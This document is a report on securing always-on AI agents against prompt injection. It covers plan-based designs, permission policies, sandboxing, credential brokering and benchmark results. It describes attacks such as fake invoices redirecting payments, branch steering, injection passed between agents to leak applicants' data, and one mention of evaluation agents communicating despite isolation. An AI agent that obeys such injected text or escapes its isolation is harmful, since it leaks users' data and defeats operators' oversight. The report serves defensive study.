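| What the attacker wants | What happens | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's tax return | The program has no step that opens the tax return, and the quarantined model has no tools | The fixed plan |
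| A payment to the attacker's account | The quarantined model returns the attacker's account number, but its label shows that it came from the attachment | The payment policy |
| Private order records in the reply | If the program used those records to draft the reply, their label would not list the supplier as a permitted reader | The mail policy |
| A false statement in the reply, such as agreement to a higher price | The reply goes to the right address with the wrong content | Nothing, unless a person reads it |

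The privileged model could prevent the false statement by writing the confirmation itself, as a fixed sentence thanking the supplier, before the attachment is opened. The attacker would then have nothing to change. This works for an acknowledgement but not for a reply that has to answer the supplier's questions.

The payment is harder. One of the sample rules from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. This stops the theft but also blocks honest payments, because the amount always comes from the invoice, which is untrusted. The user could take the account number from a saved list of suppliers and confirm only the amount. They would then have one short question to answer per invoice, with a reasonable chance of answering it carefully.

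A label records where a number came from, not whether it is right. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) discuss a test task in which the user tells the agent to read a file and pay as it says, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. This is among the few attacks that succeed against CaMeL and their own system, and they regard it as a limit of any defence that tracks data. In the invoice example, the equivalent is a convincing fake invoice, which also deceives human bookkeepers.

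### What the protection costs

AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, has 97 tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of these tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the injection attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL also processed about 2.8 times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive.

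The loss can be much larger than seven percentage points when strict policies are on. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies off and then on, using AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each. They also tested Randori, an agent they had built.

| System, with GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacked runs in which the attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
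| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| Randori, policies on | 75.0% | 430 of 432 |

With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more, so Randori's lead over CaMeL without policies may be due to chance. The drop when CaMeL's policies are enabled is more convincing, because Garby and colleagues found the same 37.5% with a second model. Many banking tasks require acting on a file's contents, which strict policies forbid.

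Even without policies, CaMeL stopped nearly every attack. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file that the plan would never include. Against these attacks, most of the benefit comes from planning before reading untrusted data, and the policies matter for the remaining third of the combinations.

Randori avoids much of the loss through endorsement. When its planning model writes the program, it can mark a particular piece of untrusted data as acceptable for a particular use, such as a payment amount from a file the user named. The model makes this choice before seeing any outside data, so an attacker cannot influence it. Randori also tests its program in an artificial environment until it works, which keeps error messages from real data out of the planning.

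Endorsement also weakens the protection. Across three models and 1,296 attacked runs, two attacks succeeded, both on the task of making a payment as instructed in a file. Without endorsement, the attack on that task failed, but one model's task completion fell from 75% to 62.5%. Garby and colleagues proved Randori's underlying guarantees in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The proofs cover the software that tracks the data, but not whether the planning model endorsed the right things.

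CaMeL may reduce task completion less with stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tasks are harder under CaMeL partly because the planning model has to write code for a tool's output before seeing any. The researchers had to add a description of what every tool returns, as would any company adopting CaMeL.

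### Writing permissions for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes a lighter approach, placing a check between the agent and its tools without changing the agent's own structure. It defines a small language for the check's rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as an exact value, a maximum or a text pattern. The check applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that no rule covers.

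Claude Code's permission rules have a similar form, but a person usually writes them once for many tasks. Progent has a model write a new policy for each request. For the invoice, the policy might allow the agent to search for mail from the supplier, write to the accounts folder, and send mail only to the supplier's address.

The agent may learn something during the task that should change the policy. A model then proposes a new policy, but that model may already have read hostile text. Progent therefore compares the new policy with the old one using a solver, a program that decides logical questions. The new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no tool calls that the old one did not allow. Any other change needs approval.

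For example, the first policy might let the agent email anyone in the user's contacts. Once the agent has found the supplier's address, Progent can restrict the rule to that address without approval. If the hostile line leads the model to add a rule for opening the tax return, the solver identifies the new permission, and the change waits for approval. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

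In tests by Shi and colleagues, 39.9% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and 1.0% against one protected by Progent. On Agent Security Bench, another collection of attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task completion stayed about the same. These tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, and assumed a careless user who approved every policy expansion. When a person reviewed the policies properly, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. The first policy alone, without later updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%.

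Narisetty and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote specifically for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but they tried only one hand-written attack on a weak model. They point out that developers have tested most designs of this kind, including CaMeL, mainly against fixed collections of attacks. Earlier defences also looked strong in such tests.

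Progent can't stop an attack that needs only permitted calls. For example, if the attacker sent the invoice, a reply containing private figures would go to an approved address through an approved tool. CaMeL's labels could catch this because they track the figures as well as the recipient. Progent is easier to add to an existing agent, but the version that requires no changes to the agent's code doesn't cover built-in tools.

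*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand, while automatically generated policies depend on a model that hostile text may deceive. The solver reduces the second risk if someone reviews the expansions more carefully than most people review approval prompts.

### What policies and plans miss

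A policy that checks one call at a time cannot easily express requirements about a whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose agent may disconnect a computer from the network only with approval. CaMeL might analyse an alert for a long time and detect only at the last step that its program doesn't include a request for approval. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks every possible path through the program before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends the path to the planning model, which can add the missing step. Because the check simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe program.

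Labels can also miss information that leaks through a program's choices. If a program sends a message only when an account balance is above a certain amount, the message reveals something about the balance even if it contains no figures. CaMeL tracks the simple form of this leak, but Garby and colleagues found that it can miss the leak when a program skips a step. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, shows that labels that track data but not a program's choices don't protect every plan.

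Attackers can also exploit the choices a plan leaves open. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the dual LLM idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent can't predict what the screen will show, so its plan has to include many alternatives. Hostile content can then push the agent towards the alternative that suits the attacker, which the paper calls branch steering. Every action is still in the approved plan, so the plan alone can't prevent this. The stronger models kept up to 57% of their usual performance under this design.

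The labels are reliable only if each source was judged correctly at the start. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if the user pastes text from a web page there, the privileged model reads that text as an instruction.

Some tasks can't have a fixed plan. If the user writes "do what Alice asks in her email", the agent has to read the email to find out which tools it needs. In one test by Garby and colleagues, the user told CaMeL to follow the instructions in a file. The privileged model wrote a fixed program, but it could carry out almost any kind of instruction the file contained, and with the policies off, this let an attack through.

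*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* finds that, with a fixed plan and a quarantined model, an injection cannot add tool calls but can still falsify the answer the user receives. For example, the agent might report the wrong total for an invoice, and the user might then pay that amount. A policy on tool calls would not apply, because the user makes the payment without the agent.

### Why always-on agents fit these designs poorly

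CaMeL and Progent both start from a request that the software can trust. An always-on agent often starts from a stranger's email, with no new request from the user. If the agent reads the email to decide what to do, its plan comes from untrusted text and it loses the protection these designs provide.

A standing instruction can sometimes replace the request. The user could write "when an invoice arrives, file it and send an acknowledgement", and the privileged model could turn that into a program once and reuse it. This suits recurring chores with a predictable form, but not a general assistant whose user expects it to work out what each message requires.

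The Rule of Two also fits always-on agents poorly. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) notes that OpenClaw has all three properties by design. Starting a new session doesn't reliably solve this, because the agent's memory may hold untrusted text. Meta concedes that the rule is hard to apply to a background process, where human approval may be "disruptive or ineffective", and plans to study whether other agents could supervise instead.

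*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) proposes dividing the work between two agents. A reader agent sees the email but can only store a summary. An acting agent has the other tools but sees only the summary, which has fixed fields for the sender, subject, main content and action items. Software also checks the summary for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and phrases common in injections. OpenClaw's documented email setup similarly uses a restricted reader.

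The summary removes much of an attacker's persuasive wording but still contains text that the attacker influenced. An "action items" field is especially risky, because the acting agent may treat a stranger's request as one of its own tasks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure with three agents that each ran CaMeL without policies. A coordinating agent fetched job applicants' details from a database through a second agent, then asked a third to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained an injected instruction. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinator included the summary in its message to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

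The researchers prove that this weakness is general. If agents can include tool results in their requests to one another, a system with more than one agent and any untrusted source can't guarantee a fixed plan, even if each agent alone can. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message into instructions, which the receiving agent's planner reads, and data, which the planner never sees. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool.

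On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the extra separation lowered task completion by another 3.2 percentage points on average. Peters-Gill and colleagues did not test OpenClaw, but the same separation would suit its reader and acting agents. The user would write the acting agent's instructions in advance, and the email summary would arrive only as data.

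Another approach, *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), keeps most private data away from the agent. In the paper's invoice example, a trusted component stores the invoice and gives the agent a reference number with a short summary, such as the supplier, amount and due date. The agent can propose sending the invoice to a manager, and a policy engine approves that exact request. Separate software then checks that the request hasn't changed and sends the invoice. If a deceived agent changes the recipient after approval, the software refuses to send it.

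With GPT-4o-mini, SecureClaw reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 31.48% to 0.64%, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 70.10% to 60.82%. A refusal can include a safe alternative, such as saving a draft for the user to approve, so an overnight task does not have to stop completely. Ma and Schmid acknowledge that a request can satisfy the policy and still not be what the user wanted.

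Few of these ideas had reached OpenClaw's security add-ons by May. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) found that most of the add-ons relied mainly on heuristics, such as recognising suspicious text, and only partly protected instructions and data. NemoClaw, one of the best known, did not separate instructions from data or track data between tool calls.

The shell is especially hard to secure because a single command can read several files, combine them and send the result elsewhere. *Flowsh* (November 2026) proposes a shell for AI agents that controls where information may flow.

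## Can an always-on agent be kept within permission limits?

An organisation can run an always-on agent in a sandbox, give it its own accounts and store its login credentials where it cannot read them. These controls don't stop a hostile email from deceiving the model, but they limit what the agent can do afterwards. Administrators have used most of them on ordinary servers for decades.

### How OpenAI runs always-on agents

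In November 2026, OpenAI described how it runs agents like OpenClaw internally. It combines trusted control services, the Codex sandbox, automatic review, a separate identity for each agent, and observability (logs and other records of what an agent does).

Control services are programs that manage an agent from outside, typically by holding its settings, starting and stopping it, and passing on its requests. Keeping them separate from the agent prevents a hijacked agent from rewriting its own rules. OpenClaw's default setup is weaker because a shell command runs under the gateway's own account and could try to edit the gateway's files directly.

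The sandbox stops a deceived agent's commands from uploading files, and it can also confine other software. Bolin gives the example of an MCP server, which would otherwise run with the user's full access.

Automatic review handles actions that have to leave the sandbox. An always-on agent needs it more than a coding session does, because the agent also runs when nobody is available to approve an action. By April, according to Trębacz and colleagues, most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed within OpenAI came from sessions with automatic review. But reviewing models do badly when users don't state the limits of a request, as with standing instructions such as "deal with my invoices."

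An agent with a separate identity logs in as itself. Other systems can then give it fewer rights than an employee has, and staff can cut it off without locking anyone out.

Logs help staff notice a harmful action, work out how far it went and stop the next one, but they cannot prevent the first. In its account of running Codex, OpenAI treats records that explain an agent's behaviour as a requirement alongside technical limits. Such records are especially useful when isolation fails, as it did when evaluation agents at OpenAI found a way to communicate with one another.

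In August, OpenClaw described an audit log that keeps the identity, order, action and outcome of each event for 30 days, but never the text of prompts and messages or the names of files. This protects users' privacy, but an investigator could see that the agent sent a message at 3:04 a.m. without being able to see what it said. According to OpenClaw's documentation, "absence of a row proves nothing", so a company that needs a complete record has to export more detailed logs to its own system.

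OpenAI sells Codex, so its account is partly an advertisement. But OpenAI also uses Codex on its own network and would be harmed if the design failed there, so its account deserves more weight than one from a company that doesn't use its own product.

### Accounts of its own

An agent that uses its owner's accounts has the same access as the owner. 1Password, which sells password managers, describes a customer who installed OpenClaw on a main laptop and became alarmed at how much it could access. The customer then moved it to a dedicated Mac mini and gave it its own email address and 1Password account, "as if it were a new hire".

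To handle invoices, the agent could have its own address at the company's domain, such as invoices@example.com. Suppliers would write to it directly, and the owner would share one accounts folder with it. If hijacked, the agent could still leak other suppliers' invoices, but it could not open the owner's tax return or private mail. The company could also tell the agent's messages from the owner's.

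The benefit is mostly lost if the owner forwards all incoming mail to the new address or shares the whole disk with the new account, because the agent can then leak nearly as much as before. Each account also needs its own password, licence and recovery procedure, and someone has to remember to close it.

Giving an agent its own identity doesn't show whom it is really working for. Fowler (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Fotis Chantzis on why identity protocols weren’t designed for agents* that login systems verify an identity once and then trust it for a set period. That works fairly well for people, whose intentions don't usually change within a few hours. An agent's behaviour can change as soon as it reads a hostile email, while its login remains valid. 1Password similarly criticises treating agents like ordinary apps, with a consent screen, one approval and a set of scopes. Both articles come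 from a company that sells identity products, but the weakness is real because a login check can't detect a confused deputy.

### Credentials outside the sandbox

A method called credential brokering lets an agent use a key without ever holding it. The agent receives a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox exchanges it for the real key:

1. The agent sends a request to an outside service, with the placeholder where the key would go.
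2. The proxy checks whether the destination is a service for which the operator has supplied a key.
3. If so, the proxy inserts the real key and forwards the request.
4. The service answers, and the proxy returns the answer to the agent.

Docker uses this method in its sandboxes and tells users to rely on it only over encrypted (HTTPS) connections. NVIDIA uses it in NemoClaw, its hardened version of OpenClaw. According to NVIDIA's *How do I keep an AI coding agent from leaking my API* (2026), the agent sends its model requests to a local address, and NVIDIA's sandbox software, OpenShell, adds the provider's key on the host machine.

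OpenClaw's credential store handles protected secrets similarly. If an agent needs a login it doesn't have partway through a task, it can ask the operator, who types the login into a separate form. The agent receives only a placeholder, which it can reuse later.

Brokering prevents theft of the key, because the placeholder is useless if an attacker copies it to another computer. The attacker can still misuse the key through the agent, because the proxy will add it to any request that goes to the right service. For example, if the agent can send mail through the broker, an attacker could make it send mail for them. The key's permissions therefore still need to be narrow.

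An August version of OpenClaw's documentation overstated the protection by claiming that "a fully compromised agent context holds nothing worth exfiltrating". The model's input would still contain the user's email and invoices, which are often what the attacker wants. The current version of OpenClaw's comparison is more careful and states that secrets can still leak through entries the agent is allowed to read, access to the host machine, and responses from permitted services.

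Some credentials have to enter the sandbox, and making them expire quickly limits the damage they can cause. OpenClaw can send a session's coding work to a temporary cloud machine called a cloud worker. OpenClaw states that the gateway creates new credentials each time it sends out work and that they expire after ten minutes. The worker can use them only for a fixed list of requests to the gateway. It reaches the model through the gateway and holds no lasting login for the model provider, GitHub or the cloud company.

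A credential that expires after ten minutes is useless to a thief who finds it in an old log file. Expiry protects much less against someone who controls the worker while it is running, because that person can act within the ten minutes, and for longer if the agent can renew its access.

### Permitted destinations

A list of permitted network destinations, like the one OpenAI sets for Codex, makes it harder to send stolen data out, but how much harder depends on what enforces the list. In August OpenClaw added an optional list for commands that run on the gateway's machine. The project says it covers "cooperating traffic only", meaning traffic that programs send through the proxy, so a program can avoid it by opening a direct connection. Wiesen had rejected his first Windows sandbox for Codex because of the same weakness.

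OpenClaw's container sandbox is stricter because it has no network connection by default, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) enforces this whatever the program does. OpenShell can instead refuse every destination that its policy doesn't list. An operator who sees a setting called an allowlist could easily miss this considerable difference.

Even if the list is strictly enforced, an agent can still leak data through a permitted service, because the service may accept data from anyone. Coding agents published their users' internal screenshots on GitHub, which would be on almost any coding agent's list. An invoice agent has to reach its mail provider, which will deliver messages to attackers as well as suppliers, so the operator also needs a rule on recipients.

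### Ending access in the middle of a task

Suppose a bookkeeper asks the company's agent at 11 a.m. to work through a year of invoices. At noon she leaves the company, and an administrator removes her access. If the harness checked her permission only when the job began, the agent will keep reading invoices on her behalf for hours after she lost access.

Removing a login from the settings doesn't necessarily stop an always-on agent's work, which may include jobs that last for days, tasks that run every week, and other agents working for it. Traditional software has this problem too, but a person's session tends to end when they go home.

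Short-lived credentials limit the delay. With a ten-minute credential that isn't renewed after the administrator's change, the bookkeeper's job would lose access by about 12:10. Checking the current permission before every tool call would stop the job at its next call. This adds a lookup to each call, which takes little compute compared with running a model. The harness also has to identify which running jobs depend on the revoked permission, including those that another agent started. Neither short-lived credentials nor permission checks can retrieve an email that the agent has already sent.

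### Where three systems draw the boundary

OpenClaw, NemoClaw and NanoClaw all offer isolation, but they isolate different things. NanoClaw is a separate agent built around containers, which are isolated environments that have their own view of the files but normally share the host's kernel. The table describes OpenClaw after an operator has turned isolation on.

| | OpenClaw, isolation on | NemoClaw | NanoClaw |
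|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the boundary | Commands, or a session's coding work | OpenClaw as a whole | The agent |
| Outside the boundary | The gateway, with its channels, settings and stored credentials | OpenShell and the key for the model provider | The rest of the host computer |
| What enforces the boundary | A container, a remote machine or OpenShell | OpenShell | A container |
| What can weaken it | Plugins, which run in the gateway | Access shared among the parts inside | Folders and logins that the operator passes in |

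OpenClaw's developers argue that separating the gateway from command execution gives more protection than isolating the entire application as one unit. A virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer, protects the host from the agent. But if it contains the shell, the chat connections and the credentials, a hijacked shell can still reach the connections and credentials. In OpenClaw's design, a command in the sandbox has no direct access to the credentials stored in the gateway.

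The details of that split look sensible. The default container has no network connection, a read-only system disk and no administrator rights. If a tool call requests the sandbox and none is available, the call fails instead of running on the host. Before sharing a folder with the container, OpenClaw checks the path twice, the second time after following any links, so a link with a harmless name can't expose a folder of keys. Operators can't switch off the list of forbidden folders.

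To run work on another of the user's machines, OpenClaw sends a sealed package and checks its digital fingerprint on download, against its manifest, and each time the package is reused. That machine can also require a separate container for every session through a local setting. Requests from the gateway can't change this setting, even if the gateway is hijacked.

All of this is the maker's description of how the system works once configured. Even then, a malicious plugin starts outside the boundary meant to contain it, next to the credentials. Wrapping the whole application contains the plugin better, because it stays inside the wrapper with everything else.

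OpenClaw describes NemoClaw as a distribution that adds kernel-level sandboxing through OpenShell. In *Nemotron Labs*, NVIDIA stresses that organisations can read and change every layer of the code, and can keep sensitive records in-house by running a model locally. It also says they need to inspect what their agents do and to intervene. These are reasonable aims, though NVIDIA sells the hardware on which local models run. NVIDIA's statement about keys concerns model providers, so an operator who connects a mailbox should check separately where the mail login is kept.

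NanoClaw's boundary is the easiest to understand. The agent can use only what is in the container and whatever the operator connects to it, which helps the operator work out what a hijacked agent could reach. But the boundary doesn't protect anything the operator has connected, and an invoice agent needs at least a mailbox and a folder to be useful.

The two approaches can work together. OpenClaw can use OpenShell as its sandbox, and an operator could run the gateway in one virtual machine and commands in another. This may be more setup than a small business needs to handle its invoices. A separate computer with separate accounts, like the customer's Mac mini, provides a good part of the benefit with much less configuration.

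### What the Trail of Bits audit found

Permission boundaries have to work in the code as well as in the design. In 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw through Patch the Planet, a programme that uses AI models to look for flaws in open-source software and has people check the results. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announced the programme in June, says it exists partly because maintainers already receive more reports than they can sort through. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week, and warns that models also produce convincing false alarms.

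OpenClaw published a recap of its own audit in September. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of that recap, puts the number of confirmed flaws at 24.

| Severity | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|
| Critical | 0 |
| High | 2 |
| Medium | 16 |
| Low | 6 |

Versions 2026.8.1 (OpenClaw 2.0) and 2026.7.33 (a long-term support release) include fixes for every flaw that needed action. Users who had updated by September already had the fixes when the recap appeared.

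The absence of critical flaws is encouraging. The earlier study of 470 advisories included critical ones, but the results aren't directly comparable because the study collected the work of many researchers, while this was a single audit. OpenAI also has ties to OpenClaw, as a partner of the OpenClaw Foundation and the employer of OpenClaw's creator, though Trail of Bits is a separate company whose reputation depends on finding flaws.

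One recurring flaw was that permissions did not carry over correctly when a request passed through several steps. For example, a restricted agent might read an invoice and ask a second agent to file it. If the second agent uses its own wider permissions and ignores the first agent's limits, a stranger's email can reach, through two permitted steps, a tool that it could never have reached directly.

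OpenClaw also had several internal names for the same thing, so a rule that blocks an agent under one name may not apply when a request uses another. The sender checks had failed in a similar way earlier in the year, when connectors relied on names that users could change.

The auditors also found cases in which OpenClaw checked one resource or action and then used a different one. OpenClaw's command approvals include a control for this kind of error. As OpenClaw described it in August, an approval covers one exact command in one folder, with the same environment settings and the same contents in any file the command names. If any of these change after the user approves, the command doesn't run. If the software can't determine exactly what will run, as with chained commands, it refuses to create an approval. This is safe but inconvenient for programmers, who often chain commands.

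According to ClawBeat, long-running agents need their permissions checked as they work, so that revoking access affects tasks already in progress.

Better design documents alone would not have prevented these flaws. OpenClaw's developers have modeled the riskiest authorization paths mathematically in TLA+, a language for describing how a system may behave, and have checked those models with software within set limits. They acknowledge that these checks don't prove anything about the program itself. An audit examines the code that people run, where a permission gets lost between two steps.

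### Treating agents like operating systems

Operating systems have had to contain untrusted programs for half a century. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, May 2026) argues that the same methods should be used to secure agents, and matches the parts of an agent with those of an operating system.

| Part of an agent | Counterpart in an operating system |
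|---|---|
| The model | An untrusted user |
| The harness | The kernel, which controls access |
| Tools | Requests that programs make to the kernel |
| Skills | Programs |
| The model's input | Working memory |
| Stored files | Disk storage |
| The gateway | The network |
| Scheduled jobs and heartbeats | The scheduler, which decides what runs when |

The most useful row treats the model as an untrusted user. An operating system checks each user's requests instead of relying on users to leave other people's files alone, and users can't override the result. On this view, the model might not follow the rules in AGENTS.md, so only the harness and the systems beneath it provide security.

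Pirch and colleagues tested the most popular agent on GitHub from each of four types: OpenClaw, the security-focused IronClaw, the deliberately small Nanobot, and NemoClaw, an agent inside a protective wrapper. Several protections failed even against an attacker with modest abilities. All four agents mixed trusted and untrusted text in the same model input, which breaks the principle that separate processes have separate memory. They also enforced their limits on file access at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that code may be able to change the limits as well.

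NemoClaw's presence on that list matters because a wrapper is supposed to make up for weaknesses in the agent it contains. It can still confine the damage to the sandbox, but a stranger's invoice and the owner's files also need a boundary between them inside the wrapper, and the wrapper doesn't create one.

The researchers conclude that established operating-system techniques could reduce many of these weaknesses, but that some things agents do remain insecure by design. They left coding agents out of the study because those products are more tightly restricted in where they run and which tools they can use. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, similarly treat the security of such agents as a software engineering problem, which they trace to the combination of untrusted input, independent action, add-ons and privileged access in a single loop.

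The comparison with operating systems is imperfect because skills are less predictable than programs. A program has fixed code, so an administrator can work out roughly which permissions it needs. A skill is a description that the model interprets, and Pirch and colleagues point out that the same skill may produce different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. As a result, nobody can list a skill's minimum permissions with much confidence.

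Keeping data separate in working memory is even harder. A kernel can keep two programs' data apart because each program runs separately. A harness would need something like the dual LLM or map-reduce pattern to do the same for two emails, which would make the agent somewhat less flexible.

OpenClaw partly protects stored memory. By August it labeled each indexed memory as coming from the owner, the agent, the system or an untrusted source, and kept the label separate from the text so that persuasive wording couldn't change it. The background process that selects long-term memories discards the untrusted ones. However, the protection doesn't cover memories that the agent writes directly, and only text from network tools marks a conversation as untrusted. An invoice that the agent saves to disk and later opens with an ordinary file tool might not trigger that marking.

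Operating systems do not check the purpose of an action either. A kernel can check whether the accounts program is allowed to write to the payments file, but not whether the invoice is genuine.

### Who permits these agents, and on what terms

Governments have begun to issue restrictions and guidance on always-on agents. China's restrictions of March 2026 target agents running in state agencies and banks, whose records would be valuable to a thief. The Australian guidance that followed the gym incident in August recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks, with human review. Restricting agents by workplace is simpler to enforce, since an administrator can search for the software. Advice by task allows more useful work, but someone has to judge the risk of each task, and most people would have thought booking a gym class was safe.

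According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Enterprise* (2026), another machine-written summary, IT departments tend to ban platforms like OpenClaw by default. To change their minds, OpenClaw announced an Enterprise platform in September with firm boundaries between groups of users and central records of what agents do. Red Hat and NVIDIA contribute to it. The platform had not reached version 1.0, so a cautious company has reason to wait.

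United Nations University's *Multi-User OpenClaw* (2026) describes how the university turned the single-user agent into a shared platform without changing its code. The OpenClaw project says that Microsoft has built a product called Autopilot on OpenClaw.

For such use, OpenClaw says that groups that don't trust one another need separate gateways, ideally under separate system accounts or on separate machines. An experimental tool can set up a container for each group. Within a gateway, an administrator can assign roles that limit what each person may do. A person gets only the rights that both the role and the login allow. For example, if the login allows reading, writing and approving, but the role allows only reading and writing, the person can't approve anything. OpenClaw describes these roles as a way to organise colleagues, not as protection against a hostile one.

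For a hardened installation, OpenClaw tells administrators to turn on the sandbox for every session, make the working folder read-only unless the agent owns it, and put a login system in front of the gateway. They should also give new users no rights until someone assigns a role, move credentials out of the settings files, export the logs, and schedule regular checks for settings that have drifted. A company with a security team can do this in a few days, but a sole trader probably won't and will keep the default installation, which runs commands without approval.

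## How much does the design matter compared with the model inside it?

In 2026 several groups tested agents by changing either the model or the software around it while keeping the other the same. Both changes made a large difference to how often attacks worked. A sole trader who leaves OpenClaw's permissions alone can still make attacks less likely to succeed by choosing a model that rarely obeys hostile text, but this may not be enough. The damage a successful attack can do depends mainly on what the agent can access, and few of the tests measured it.

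### The Trajectory Labs test

In July 2026 Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios against Claude Code and Codex, ten times each. Anthropic commissioned the work but did not see the scenarios beforehand. In real use, a successful attack would have done something irreversible, such as stealing private data or committing financial fraud.

| Model and harness | Checks | Attacks that succeeded |
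|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | None (full access) | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | None | 0.09% on average |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | Auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |

Adding a reviewer (Auto-review) cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 to 42. Changing the model made a much bigger difference. The Claude models with no checks failed about 60 times less often than Sol did with Auto-review. Some of that gap may come from the harness, since Sol ran in Codex and the Claude models ran in Claude Code. The Claude models' 0.09% failure rate is also based on very few successful attacks, only two in 2,160 if it covers the three models in the last row.

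Checks matter more when the model is easier to deceive. Anthropic's July report on its testing of Claude Opus 5 (the model's system card) includes a browser test with 129 environments and ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 and 3.70% against Opus 5. With auto mode on, none succeeded against either model.

The Trajectory Labs figures warrant some caution because Anthropic paid for the test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 also lists the firm among its contracted testers, with roughly 74 hours of work on that model's safeguards. Companies often pay their own auditors, but a firm with repeat contracts isn't fully independent.

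The testers had tuned the attacks to Claude Opus 4.7. This may have made Anthropic's newer models look less secure, if attacks carry over best between related models, or more secure, if Anthropic had already fixed Opus 4.7's weaknesses in them.

Both harnesses used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the safeguards in the makers' own browser extensions. Sol failed more often in browser tasks. Both products have also changed since the test. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic said that this could change the results.

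A clean record over 720 attempts does not prove that the true rate is zero. Even if the attempts were independent, a true rate of 0.4% would produce such a record about one time in twenty.

Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode beats constant approval prompts but asked for independent confirmation of the injection results. Less than three weeks later, Willison wrote about an attack on auto mode with Opus 5 by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who put the attack's success rate at 80%. In a few cases, the classifier blocked the agent's own attempt to stop the harmful code. Rehberger's result is compatible with the Trajectory Labs result, because Trajectory Labs used a fixed set of attacks, while Rehberger looked for one that would beat this defence.

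### One model in several harnesses

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in each of three agents. Each of the 128 test cases hid a hostile instruction in something the agent had to read for an ordinary task, and every case ran three times. The table gives the attack success rates and simple averages calculated from them.

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent | Nanobot | Average |
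|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% | 52.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% | 67.2% |
| Average | 55.2% | 42.4% | 33.0% | 43.5% |

The best and worst models differ by 43 percentage points on average, and the best and worst harnesses by 22, so the choice of model mattered about twice as much in this test. But the harness's effect varied widely by model. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot, and DeepSeek did worse in Hermes than in OpenClaw, while the other three models did better.

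Well-known models were not always safer. In OpenClaw, attacks succeeded in 75.6% of runs against GPT-5.5 and 47.7% against Claude Opus 4.7, both higher rates than against MiniMax M3. Bai and colleagues tested a version of OpenClaw from March, so the figures don't cover version 2.0.

Part of the harness's effect seems to come from how it presents information to the model. In one case, GLM-5.2 released newly changed credentials in OpenClaw but rejected the same hostile request in Nanobot. Bai and colleagues suggest that the harnesses differ in how they describe the source of a text and what the user has authorised.

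Their results also show that recognising an attack does not reliably stop it. With MiniMax M3 in OpenClaw, the agent identified a security risk in 97.9% of runs, but the attack succeeded in 31.2%, so in at least 29% of runs the agent identified a risk and the attack still succeeded. A permission rule that forbids the action would block it whether or not the model acted on its own warning.

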